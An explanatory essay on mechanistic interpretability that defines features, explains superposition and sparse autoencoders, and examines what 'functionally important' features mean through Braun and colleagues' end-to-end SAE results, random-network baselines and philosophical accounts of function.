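# Functionally important features and the limits of behaviour-preserving explanations in mechanistic interpretability

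## What is a feature, and what is mechanistic interpretability trying to explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network, whereas most other testing compares only inputs and outputs. They usually describe what they find in terms of features, which are parts of the internal computation small enough to examine one at a time. An example is a part that is active whenever the text is about rivers.

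Such work is needed because of how people build these systems. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and training then sets the weights, which number in the billions for a large language model. Nobody decides what any one weight is for. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what anyone knows about how they do it. To narrow this gap, an explanation would have to describe the network accurately and be short enough for a person to follow, and it is hard to do both. Disagreement among researchers about what a feature is makes this harder.

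### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Suppose its input is "The fisherman sat on the river". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in this example, we treat each word as one token. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Together, these probabilities are called the output distribution. Here the model might give "bank" a probability of 0.7, "bed" 0.2 and all other tokens a combined 0.1 (the numbers are invented). To write a longer text, the software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. When interpretability researchers talk about a language model's behaviour, they mostly mean these next-token distributions over some set of inputs.

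The model uses a stack of layers to get from the words to the probabilities. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and each layer then computes new vectors from the previous ones. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token position for a given input. The river sentence has six tokens, so it has six activations at every layer.

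Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer makes two additions to a running total called the residual stream. The first comes from attention, which carries information between positions, so the vector at "river" can reflect that somebody was sitting. The second comes from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at "river" into the output distribution, so anything the model has computed about sitting, fishermen and rivers can affect the next token only through that vector.

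### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron here is one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP, just after the nonlinear function. Early interpretability researchers studied networks neuron by neuron, with some success, because some neurons track one recognisable thing. Many others are active on several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. An invented but typical example is a neuron that is active on river scenes, error messages in computer code and Portuguese surnames.

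The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. It combines two ideas. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, that the concept is more strongly present the further the activation extends along that direction, and that adding more of the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The second is that feature directions don't have to be exactly at right angles. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network could represent three features in it by setting their directions 120 degrees apart. The features would then interfere, so that an activation containing one unit of the first would also register as minus one half of each of the other two. Interference can be much smaller in a space of several thousand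 dimensions, which holds a vast number of directions almost at right angles to one another. If only a few features are present on any given token, the small errors seldom add up to a large one. Under superposition, each neuron's axis overlaps with many feature directions, so the neuron responds to many features.

This account remains a hypothesis, although *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used it as the basis for studying Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has no more features than neurons, so their existence doesn't establish superposition. They also treat the linear representation hypothesis as an approximation that holds for some concepts, since networks appear to encode others along curves or across several interacting dimensions. Single coordinates in the residual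 stream are suspect for a simpler reason. The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes somewhat special. No operation in the residual stream does the same, so a feature there could lie in any direction.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

If features are directions, and there are more of them than dimensions, we need a way to find them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary is a set of vectors $d_1, \dots, d_F$ with the same number of dimensions as $x$, and $F$ is much larger than that number.

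The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how much of each dictionary element the activation contains:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so that many elements can be entirely absent. The second half, the decoder, adds the elements back together in those amounts, plus a constant vector $c$:

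$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following quantity, averaged over a large number of activations, as small as possible:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rewritten version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active element. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty, so a higher value gives fewer active elements and a worse reconstruction.

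For the activation at "river", the result might be 3.1 times element 88,012, plus 1.4 times element 407, plus a few other elements and a remainder that the dictionary doesn't capture. Training doesn't name these elements. A researcher (or, increasingly, another language model) looks at the texts on which element 88,012 is most active, sees rivers, lakes and canals, and labels it "bodies of water". This label is a guess and can be wrong even when the decomposition is accurate.

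Researchers want to keep the number of active elements low, but gradient descent cannot reduce that number directly, because it changes only in jumps and gradient descent needs a slope to follow. The penalty therefore uses the sum of the amounts, which does have a slope. Each amount is multiplied by the length of its dictionary vector, because otherwise the SAE could halve every amount, double every vector, and lower its penalty without using fewer elements. The penalty also reduces the amounts of elements that are plainly present. One variant, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest amounts on each input.

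The objective depends only on the activation, not on the model's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) therefore sought functionally important features, meaning those that matter for explaining the network's behaviour on the training distribution.

### What researchers mean by "feature"

The word "feature" has at least five meanings. The river sentence could have a feature in each sense below, and these need not be the same feature.

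| A feature is | In the river sentence |
|---|---|
| a neuron | one number in an MLP that is high at "river" |
| a direction | a vector along which the activation extends whenever the text concerns water |
| a dictionary element | element 88,012 of a particular SAE, present in the amount 3.1 |
| a node in a circuit | a unit whose effect on later layers raises the probability of "bank" |
| a human concept | "body of water", however the network encodes it |

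A circuit (fourth row) is a part of the network's computational graph that produces some behaviour. Its nodes are units such as attention heads, MLPs or dictionary elements, and its edges are the routes by which one node affects another.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list the first four uses and attribute the confusion to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis". They adopt a purely geometric definition, under which a feature is any subspace (a line, a plane or something larger) of the space in which the researcher represents the activations. Further evidence is needed to show whether a feature means anything to a person.

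Other recent definitions require features to be interpretable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) does not require a direction and counts any component that represents the model's internals in a way a human can understand. By contrast, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit of an SAE and treats the relation between such units and human concepts as an open question. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects it. Strengthening or suppressing the structure should therefore change the behaviour associated with that concept.

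These definitions classify the same objects differently. A direction that has a large effect on the model's predictions is a feature for Joshi and colleagues even if no one can say what it stands for, but it fails any definition that requires human understanding. If an SAE element is active only on rivers and removing it never changes the output, it is a feature in the dictionary sense but fails the causal test. The first case is the bigger problem for anyone who wants a full account of a network, because a definition that requires human understanding excludes part of the computation in advance. Barez and colleagues seem to recognise this problem. They allow that a concept may be a reusable unit of information with no natural human description, though elsewhere they tie the word "feature" to concepts that humans can interpret.

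Mechanistic interpretability has no agreed formal definition of a feature. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists this definition among the open problems for theorists, and notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition even of a "mechanistic description". According to the paper, researchers do share the working assumptions that activations hold the values of internal variables, that layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits carry out algorithms people can at least partly understand.

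In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) respond to the same disorder by asking researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a neuron that tracks rivers should check whether the rest of the activation carries the same information, and those who find a pattern spread over thousands of neurons should check whether a few of them would be enough. This seems sensible, and it fits the loosest workable definition of a feature as a candidate unit of the network's computation, most often a direction in activation space. However, the standard a candidate must meet depends on what the explanation is for.

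### Accurate and concise

Hu and colleagues describe the field's task as "succinctly explaining the behavior of neural networks" through their internals, and Braun and colleagues want methods that explain behaviour "concisely and accurately". An explanation is accurate, in this sense, if it reproduces or predicts what the network does, and concise if it uses few, simple parts.

Either demand is easy to meet without the other. The complete list of weights, together with the rules for multiplying them, is a perfectly accurate account of a language model, but someone could use it to compute the probability of "bank" without understanding the model. "It predicts text" is short and true of every language model, but it gives no reason to expect "bank" rather than "bed". Simon and colleagues use an old image to make this point about theories of learning: a map as detailed as the world would be as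 large as the world, and of little use.

The induction circuit is an example between these extremes. Given a sequence such as A B C A B, a small transformer with two attention layers can predict C. An attention head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at C contains information about the B before it. At the final B, a head in the second layer attends to the position that contains information about an earlier B and raises the probability of the token there, which is C. This explanation has two parts and covers arbitrary repeated sequences, including untested ones. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, so the two-part explanation is less complete for them.

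To compare explanations, researchers need to quantify both virtues. They usually replace part of the model with the explanation, for example an activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and see how the output changes.

KL divergence measures how far the altered output distribution $Q$ is from the original $P$. It equals $\sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$ over all tokens $t$, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the model's next-token probabilities for the river sentence change from 0.7 for "bank", 0.2 for "bed" and 0.1 for everything else to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.085, using natural logarithms and counting "everything else" as a single token.

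Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a body of text. If the text continues with "bank", the same alteration raises the loss from 0.357 to 0.693, an increase of 0.336. The change in loss can differ from the KL divergence because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the actual next token. An alteration that only moves probability among the other tokens leaves cross-entropy unchanged but produces a positive KL divergence.

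Researchers usually measure conciseness by L0, the average number of dictionary elements or components active on one input position. L0 was below 300 in the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, which had dictionaries of roughly one million to 34 million elements. L0 does not account for the size of the dictionary, which is one reason some researchers prefer description length, the number of bits needed to state an explanation and apply it to the data.

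Two further operations test individual parts. The first, ablation, removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. If ablating the "bodies of water" element makes "bank" less likely after "river", the element affected that prediction.

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and observes the output. For example, they might run the model on "The patient sat on the hospital", copy a middle-layer activation at "hospital" into the same layer at "river" in another run, and check whether the prediction moves from "bank" towards "bed".

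## What does it mean to call a feature functionally important?

Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it is "important for explaining the network's behavior on the training distribution". The definition comes from their criticism of SAEs trained only to reconstruct activations. An activation can contain a good deal of information that later layers don't use, so the resulting dictionary may describe the structure of the input text but miss much of the network's computation.

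This wouldn't matter if activations were sums of a small, fixed set of features, because an SAE would then find all of them. But when researchers enlarge the dictionary, they see feature splitting, in which several elements replace one and each covers a smaller part of the data. In the limit, every data point could have its own element. A dictionary of limited size has to leave something out, and under the usual objective, what it leaves out depends on reconstruction error.

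### A large direction that does nothing

Suppose an activation has two directions at right angles. Along direction A lies a number $a$, which is 10 or −10 with equal probability. Along direction B lies a number $b$, which is 1 or −1, independently of $a$. A has variance 100 and B has variance 1. Let $a$ record whether the text came from a newspaper or a website, and $b$ whether the sentence is about the edge of a river or its bottom. The later layers ignore $a$ and compute

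$$P(\text{bank}) = \frac{1}{1 + 9^{-b}}$$

with the remaining probability going to "bed". So "bank" gets 0.9 when $b = 1$ and 0.1 when $b = -1$. Now replace each number in turn by its average, which is zero.

| Removed | Squared error | KL divergence | Probability of "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | unchanged |
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 0.5 on every input |

A reconstruction that keeps only B preserves all the behaviour, even though it captures just 1% of the variance. The other 99% is captured by keeping only A, which loses all the behaviour.

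Because of this mismatch, the sparsity penalty can produce a bad dictionary. Suppose an SAE has one element of length 1 along each direction, and each element is active for one of the direction's two values and inactive for the other. If the true values are $\pm m$ and the SAE reproduces them as $\pm s$, the average squared error is $(m-s)^2$. The element must contribute $2s$ on half the inputs, so the average penalty is $\lambda s$. The sum of the error and the penalty is smallest at $s = m - \lambda/2$, or at zero once $\lambda$ reaches $2m$. The SAE therefore drops B when $\lambda$ reaches 2 but keeps A until $\lambda$ reaches 20. When $\lambda$ is between 2 and 20, the dictionary contains the useless direction and lacks the one that determines the output.

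Real dictionaries have thousands of elements and may have room for both, so the example shows only that the two rankings can be opposite. But in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, Braun and colleagues found a direction of low functional importance that a reconstruction-trained SAE represented faithfully and one of their output-trained SAEs did not. Their output-trained dictionaries also needed fewer active elements for the same behaviour, which suggests that the problem affects more than one direction.

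*activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, broadens this criticism by distinguishing "features of the activations", which describe the statistics of a layer, from "features of the model", which are the units in which the network computes. In one of the post's examples, ten neurons together approximate the function $x^2$. The next layer reads only one direction in their ten-dimensional activation space, and that direction can be identified only from the outgoing weights. A decomposition of the activations alone would almost certainly miss it.

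In another of the post's examples, which has no useless direction, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with elements for colours and shapes needs two active elements per object, while a dictionary with one element for each combination needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations. This case is harder for Braun and colleagues than the variance example, because both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations exactly and so preserve the output. Training on the output wouldn't by itself pick out colour and shape.

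The post's case is suggestive, but a commenter defending it on *activation space interpretability may be doomed* conceded that it is not conclusive. Another commenter pointed out that structure in the data isn't merely contamination. Someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still can't tell whether it is safe without learning from the data what A and B are.

*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, another forum post, describes a hypothetical language model whose training data excluded Wikipedia. A researcher trains an SAE on that model's activations, using text that includes Wikipedia, and finds an element for Wikipedia's citation syntax. The worry is limited to elements that exist only because a concept is common in the SAE's training text, when the model makes no use of it. The post does not object to an SAE missing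 a feature because its training text lacked the concept.

### Four claims about one component

"The model has a feature for river banks" could mean that information about river banks is present in the activations, that some component affects the output, that the component affects the output in a particular way, or that the behaviour can't be explained without it. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

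A researcher can show that information is decodable by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read it from the activations. Direction A passes this test perfectly, since its sign gives the source of the text. Labels on SAE elements mostly rest on the same kind of evidence. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* points out that automated labels depend entirely on the texts in which an element is active, and are in principle independent of the element's influence on behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise calls explanations based on an element's most strongly activating examples correlational.

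Showing that a feature has a causal effect requires an intervention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as altering parts of a supposed mechanism piecemeal to learn what each contributes. Of the two directions, only direction B has an effect. But an effect alone doesn't establish what a direction's function is. If removing a direction makes the model produce gibberish, we wouldn't conclude that the direction's function is to prevent gibberish.

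A component's causal role is what it responds to and what it does as a result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats these as two halves of a functional description and favours having both. Calling B the "edge of the river" feature means claiming that the edge of a river activates it and that later layers use it to raise the probability of "bank". An intervention that has the expected effect doesn't establish this. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that copying activations along a chosen subspace can change behaviour exactly as intended even when the subspace doesn't play the role researchers assign to it.

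The philosopher Timo Freiesleben combines some of these claims much as Barez and colleagues do. Under his definition, part of a model represents a concept only if it both responds to the concept and affects the concept's role in the prediction. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* adopts this definition as a working hypothesis. The definition is stricter than decodability, but it still leaves open whether an explanation needs the part.

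| Claim | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| The information is decodable | Yes, the source of the text | Yes, edge or bottom |
| The component has a causal effect | No | Yes |
| It has the role its label states | No | Yes, by construction; in a real model this needs further tests |
| An explanation needs it | No | Yes, unless another part supplies the same information |

### Why importance depends on the rest of the explanation

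The condition in the last cell matters a great deal. Suppose the network holds two copies of the river information, $b_1$ and $b_2$, in separate directions. The copies are equal on every training input, and the later layers add them:

$$P(\text{bank}) = \frac{1}{1 + 3^{-(b_1 + b_2)}}$$

When $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both 1, "bank" again gets probability 0.9. Setting $b_2$ to zero lowers this to 0.75, a KL divergence of about 0.072, so $b_2$ affects the output, and by symmetry so does $b_1$.

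An explanation of the behaviour needs only one of them. The rule "compute $P(\text{bank})$ from $b_1$ and count it twice" reproduces every output on the training distribution. To put this in general terms, let $E$ be the set of features in an explanation and $D(E)$ the smallest divergence from the model's outputs that any rule using only those features can achieve. The importance of feature $i$ to the explanation is then

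$$D(E \setminus \{i\}) - D(E)$$

If $E$ contains both copies, $b_2$ has importance zero, because a rule that uses only $b_1$ does just as well. If $E$ contains only $b_2$, its importance is 0.368, since without it the best rule gives "bank" 0.5 every time. The network is the same in both cases, and so is the effect of ablating $b_2$. Averaging over the possible sets $E$ would give each copy 0.184, but whether to average is the researcher's choice. A dictionary might also contain a single element pointing halfway between the two directions, and then neither copy would appear in the explanation.

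Whether a component has an effect depends on the inputs and on what the researcher replaces the component with, but not on the explanation. Having an effect is also a weak criterion, because most directions in a large network probably have some tiny effect on something, and a concise explanation has to leave nearly all of them out. Braun and colleagues' definition therefore applies most naturally to a whole set of features. Whether one feature is functionally important has no definite answer until the researcher has chosen the other features in the set, and even then the definition gives no threshold for importance.

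The definition also doesn't specify what counts as "explaining". Braun and colleagues measure it by agreement with the model's original outputs, and they argue that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring a causal chain from input to output with no unexplained gaps. The rule that counts $b_1$ twice matches the model's outputs perfectly but fails the stricter standard, because it omits one of the two routes by which the network reaches its answer.

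### Plausible features in random networks

If SAEs detect what a network has learned, they should find much less in an untrained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by comparing trained and random versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

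They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three random versions of each. The first was the model before its first training step. In the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained token vectors. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so two occurrences of "river" had unrelated vectors. They allowed each SAE 32 active elements per position and trained most of the SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text.

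Heap and colleagues then sampled 100 elements from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe each one from the texts in which it was active. Using only the description, the same model predicted whether the element was active on highlighted tokens in other examples. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. The random versions scored lower in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as model size increased.

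The elements help to explain the scores. One, from a fully randomised model, was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another, from a model before its first training step, was active on "trainers". Its label first described people who train others, although one of the element's top examples was about Asics shoes.

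Such elements are possible because text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the possible tokens and topics. Suppose the input to a layer is $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which is a sum of different directions in the same sparse amounts. An SAE can recover those amounts even though $W$ is random. Heap and colleagues found in toy models that this structure can survive a nonlinear layer, and that random layers may also add sparsity. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

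Commenters in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, blamed the evaluation method (the salmon is a dead fish in which a brain-scanning study found apparent activity). Their main argument was that elements active on a single token are the easiest to describe and predict, so a random network full of them will score well. They expected elements from trained models to be much better on inspection. They also noted that Anthropic's researchers had made a similar comparison in 2023 on a one-layer model. The random version had many single-token elements, but the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

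Heap and colleagues' measurements support this reply. They calculated how widely each element's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, and some elements were active on many tokens while still fitting their descriptions. In random models the elements stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained models learn, and they cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Their result undermines the inference that a high average interpretability score reflects a learned computation. This matters because such scores had been one of the main reasons for thinking that SAE elements were the network's own units.

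In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the model. They fixed either the dictionary vectors or the encoder at random values, or let each dictionary vector move only a limited distance from a random start. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, these restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour.

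These baselines are only partly random. When the dictionary is fixed, the encoder can still learn when each element should be active. In the version with limited movement, a vector can turn by up to about 37 degrees, enough to gain a component of 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to its original one. The similar scores are still evidence against the metrics, but they don't show that the restricted SAEs learned nothing.

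Korznikov and colleagues ran a more direct test on synthetic data. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Three of four SAE designs captured about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them the most frequent. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. No network used these activations, so the test can't show whether SAEs miss functionally important features. But it complicates the idea that SAEs faithfully describe the data rather than functionally important features, since all four missed most of the directions used to build the data. The weaker complaint that reconstruction favours whatever is common or large holds up better.

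### Present role and past selection

Calling something functional can be a claim about what it does now or about why it is there. Philosophers of biology have argued over this for decades, often using the heart as an example. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only pumping seems to be its function.

Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) defines a part's function by its present role in a system, regardless of how the part came to exist. To explain what a complex system can do, we analyse it into parts with simpler capacities, and a part's function is the capacity that the analysis cites. The heart's function is to pump in an account of circulation, but it could be to thump in an account of how a body gives diagnostic information to a doctor with a stethoscope.

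Larry Wright's *Functions* (1973) makes a thing's origin essential to its function. On his account, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Thumping isn't the heart's function, since hearts aren't there because they thump. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), developed the "because" into a history of selection. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce, and so there are hearts now. This account makes sense of malfunction, because a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. That is hard to say if function depends on present capacity.

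Training resembles selection in one respect, since it changes weights according to their effect on the loss. Wright's formula carries over fairly easily, because we can say that a feature is there because it improved predictions. Millikan's and Neander's accounts need more adjustment, since training repeatedly modifies a single network and involves no population of ancestors and descendants. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the question of why a model produced a certain output from the question of why it developed that behaviour. They think interpretability has concentrated too much on the first question.

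Braun and colleagues' definition uses the training distribution only to settle which inputs count, so it doesn't depend on the network's history. Someone with the final weights and a sample of suitable text could apply it without knowing anything about the training run. This makes the definition much closer to Cummins's view. The capacity to be explained is producing certain output distributions on certain inputs, and a feature matters to the extent that the analysis relies on it. This also accounts for the case of the two copies, since on Cummins's view a part has a function only relative to an analysis. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible position from the philosophy of science. They argue that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for their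 purposes, and shouldn't assume that a network has one true set of parts.

The resemblance isn't exact, because Cummins's account specifies what a part's function is, whereas Braun and colleagues' definition covers only how much the part matters. A feature could be functionally important even if nobody knows what it does.

The accounts also treat mistakes differently. An accident of training might leave the model with a feature that makes it wrongly predict "bed" in sentences about river banks. Explaining the model's behaviour requires this feature, so it is functionally important by the definition, and removing it will increase KL divergence from the original outputs. On a selected-effect account, producing that error isn't the feature's function, because training didn't preserve the feature for making predictions worse. Removing the feature could also lower cross-entropy loss, in which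 case a researcher who looked only for increases would overlook it.

The accounts differ most clearly on a feature that training produced but the model no longer uses. Suppose a network learns, early in training, a direction that is active inside brackets, and its later layers use this direction to predict the closing bracket. Later in training, the network develops a more reliable mechanism, and the weights that read the old direction fall to zero. The direction is still active inside every pair of brackets. A probe can decode it, an SAE may have an element for it, and its label will be accurate, but ablating it does not change the model's output.

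The old bracket feature has no functional importance under Braun and colleagues' definition, and no function in producing the model's current output on Cummins's account. It also has no function under Wright's formula, since it no longer causes the model to close brackets. On Millikan's and Neander's accounts, closing brackets is still its function because the feature was selected for doing so, although it would lose that function on a version that counted only recent selection. Williams and colleagues describe a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information and so drive behaviour. Whether the unused feature still represents brackets therefore depends on the account of function. A researcher can ignore the feature when predicting the model's next token, but would need it to explain how the model learned to close brackets.

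## What happens when features are trained to preserve the model's output?

Braun and colleagues built their idea of functional importance into SAE training. They trained three kinds of SAE on the same layers of the same model, each with a different loss. As they had hoped, the SAEs trained to preserve the model's output needed far fewer elements. But some of these SAEs preserved the model's predictions while changing how its later layers arrived at them.

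### Three losses for one SAE

All three kinds rewrite an activation $x$ as $\hat{x}$ and include a sparsity penalty $\lambda S$, where $S$ is the sum of the amounts $f_i(x)$. Every dictionary vector has length 1, so the penalty doesn't need to include their lengths. Braun and colleagues froze the language model's weights and trained only the SAE.

The local loss is the ordinary reconstruction loss:

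$$L_{\text{local}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S$$

The end-to-end loss requires running the model twice on the same text. The first run is normal and gives an output distribution $P$. In the second run, $\hat{x}$ takes the place of $x$, and the remaining layers compute a new distribution $Q$ from it. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the two:

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL} + \lambda S$$

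The reconstruction error has gone. The SAE may change the activation in any way that leaves the predictions alone.

The third loss adds a penalty when the activations in later layers differ between the two runs. If the model has $N$ layers, the SAE is at layer $l$, and $h_k$ and $\hat{h}_k$ are the normal and altered activations at layer $k$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL} + \lambda S + \frac{\beta}{N-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{N-1}\|h_k - \hat{h}_k\|^2$$

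where "ds" stands for "downstream" and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so there is still no direct penalty for failing to reconstruct $x$ itself.

### Fewer elements for the same performance

The main experiments used GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Braun and colleagues gave each SAE 46,080 dictionary elements and trained it on 400,000 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long. For closer study, they picked three SAEs that raised the cross-entropy loss by similar amounts, all from layer 6, about halfway through the model.

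| Training loss | L0 | Live elements | Cross-entropy loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | about 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | about 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | about 15,000 | 0.125 |

A live element is one that was active at least once in 500,000 tokens. The unaltered model had a loss of 3.139, and an increase of 0.145 means that the geometric mean of the model's probability for the actual next token fell by about 13.5%. The local SAE used two and a half times as many elements per token as the end-to-end SAE for nearly the same increase in loss. With the same number of active elements per token (L0), both kinds of output-trained SAE increased the loss by less than 45% as much as the local SAEs did. Giving the local SAEs a larger dictionary or twice as much training text made no noticeable difference.

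Some of the saving seems to come from less feature splitting. The local SAE had separate elements for the word "by" in "goes by", "led by", "stop by", "killed by" and other phrases. The corresponding elements in the SAE trained with the later-layer term were active on "by" or "from" in many different contexts. Distinguishing between the phrases helps to reconstruct the activation, but apparently does little for the next-token prediction.

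Training with the output losses took 2 to 3.5 times as long across the layers tested, because each step has to run the rest of the model and backpropagate through it. At layer 6, training time rose from 4 hours 45 minutes to 11 hours 20 minutes on one GPU.

Braun and colleagues also tested whether the elements had become harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo described about 200 elements from each SAE, and GPT-3.5 Turbo tried to predict their activity from the descriptions. At similar L0, the average scores for local SAEs and SAEs with the later-layer term differed by at most 0.03, which was not significant. At similar loss increase, the SAEs with the later-layer term scored higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and 0.10 at layer 6, with no significant difference at layer 10. There was therefore no sign that the later-layer term made elements harder to interpret, although Heap and colleagues' later results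 with random transformers make such scores weak evidence of anything more. The comparison also left out the SAEs trained on output alone, which were the most troubling of the three types.

### The same predictions by another route

Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained on output alone reconstructed activations in the layers after the SAE much worse than local SAEs did, even though the predictions were about equally good. Those layers kept the original model's weights, but they received different inputs and reached similar outputs through different intermediate values.

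Part of the difference is scale. GPT-2 rescales the residual-stream vector before each attention or MLP step, so an SAE can shrink the vector without much effect on the output. At layer 6, excluding the first token position, the end-to-end SAE's reconstructed activations had on average 31% of the original length, compared with 92% for the local SAE. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the output-trained SAEs did much better, but their activations in later layers still matched the originals less closely than the local SAE's did.

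A small example shows how an output loss permits such detours. Let an activation hold two numbers. The first is $b$ from the earlier example, 1 for a river's edge and −1 for its bottom. The second, $c$, records talk of money and is 0 in every sentence about rivers. The next layer copies both numbers, and the output depends on their sum:

$$P(\text{bank}) = \frac{1}{1 + 9^{-(b+c)}}$$

An SAE that reconstructs $(b, 0)$ as $(0, b)$ leaves every prediction in the river sentences unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero. But according to the SAE's explanation, the model's money direction determines the choice between the edge of the river and the bottom. The same goes for any mixture $((1-t)b,\ tb)$.

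The sparsity penalty makes this worse. Suppose the SAE uses one element, active for one of $b$'s two values. If the element points along $b$, the average amount is 1. If it points halfway between the two directions, the average amount is only 0.71, because both coordinates contribute to the sum. Training on output and sparsity would therefore favour the halfway direction, which the model never uses in river sentences.

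A real network has many more such routes, and the random starting point of training could determine which of them an SAE finds. Braun and colleagues tested this by training each kind of SAE again with a different random seed, which changed the starting weights and the sample of text. They then matched each dictionary vector to the closest one in the other run. Local SAEs and those with the later-layer term learned similar features both times. The SAEs trained on output alone learned quite different features, although their L0 and loss increase barely changed.

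This is the paper's most important result for anyone who wants to say that such features belong to the model itself. Both dictionaries explain the behaviour equally well by the output test, so the test gives no reason to prefer one dictionary's list of important features over the other's. Each feature may be functionally important relative to its own dictionary, in the sense of the previous section, but it doesn't follow that the original model computes with it.

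### What the later-layer loss repairs

With the third loss, the errors in later layers were almost the same as for local SAEs, the features were stable between seeds, and the SAEs kept most of the reduction in active elements. Since the later layers are the model's own, an exact match to their normal activations would mean they were carrying out their normal computation. A close match is good evidence that their computation departs only slightly from normal.

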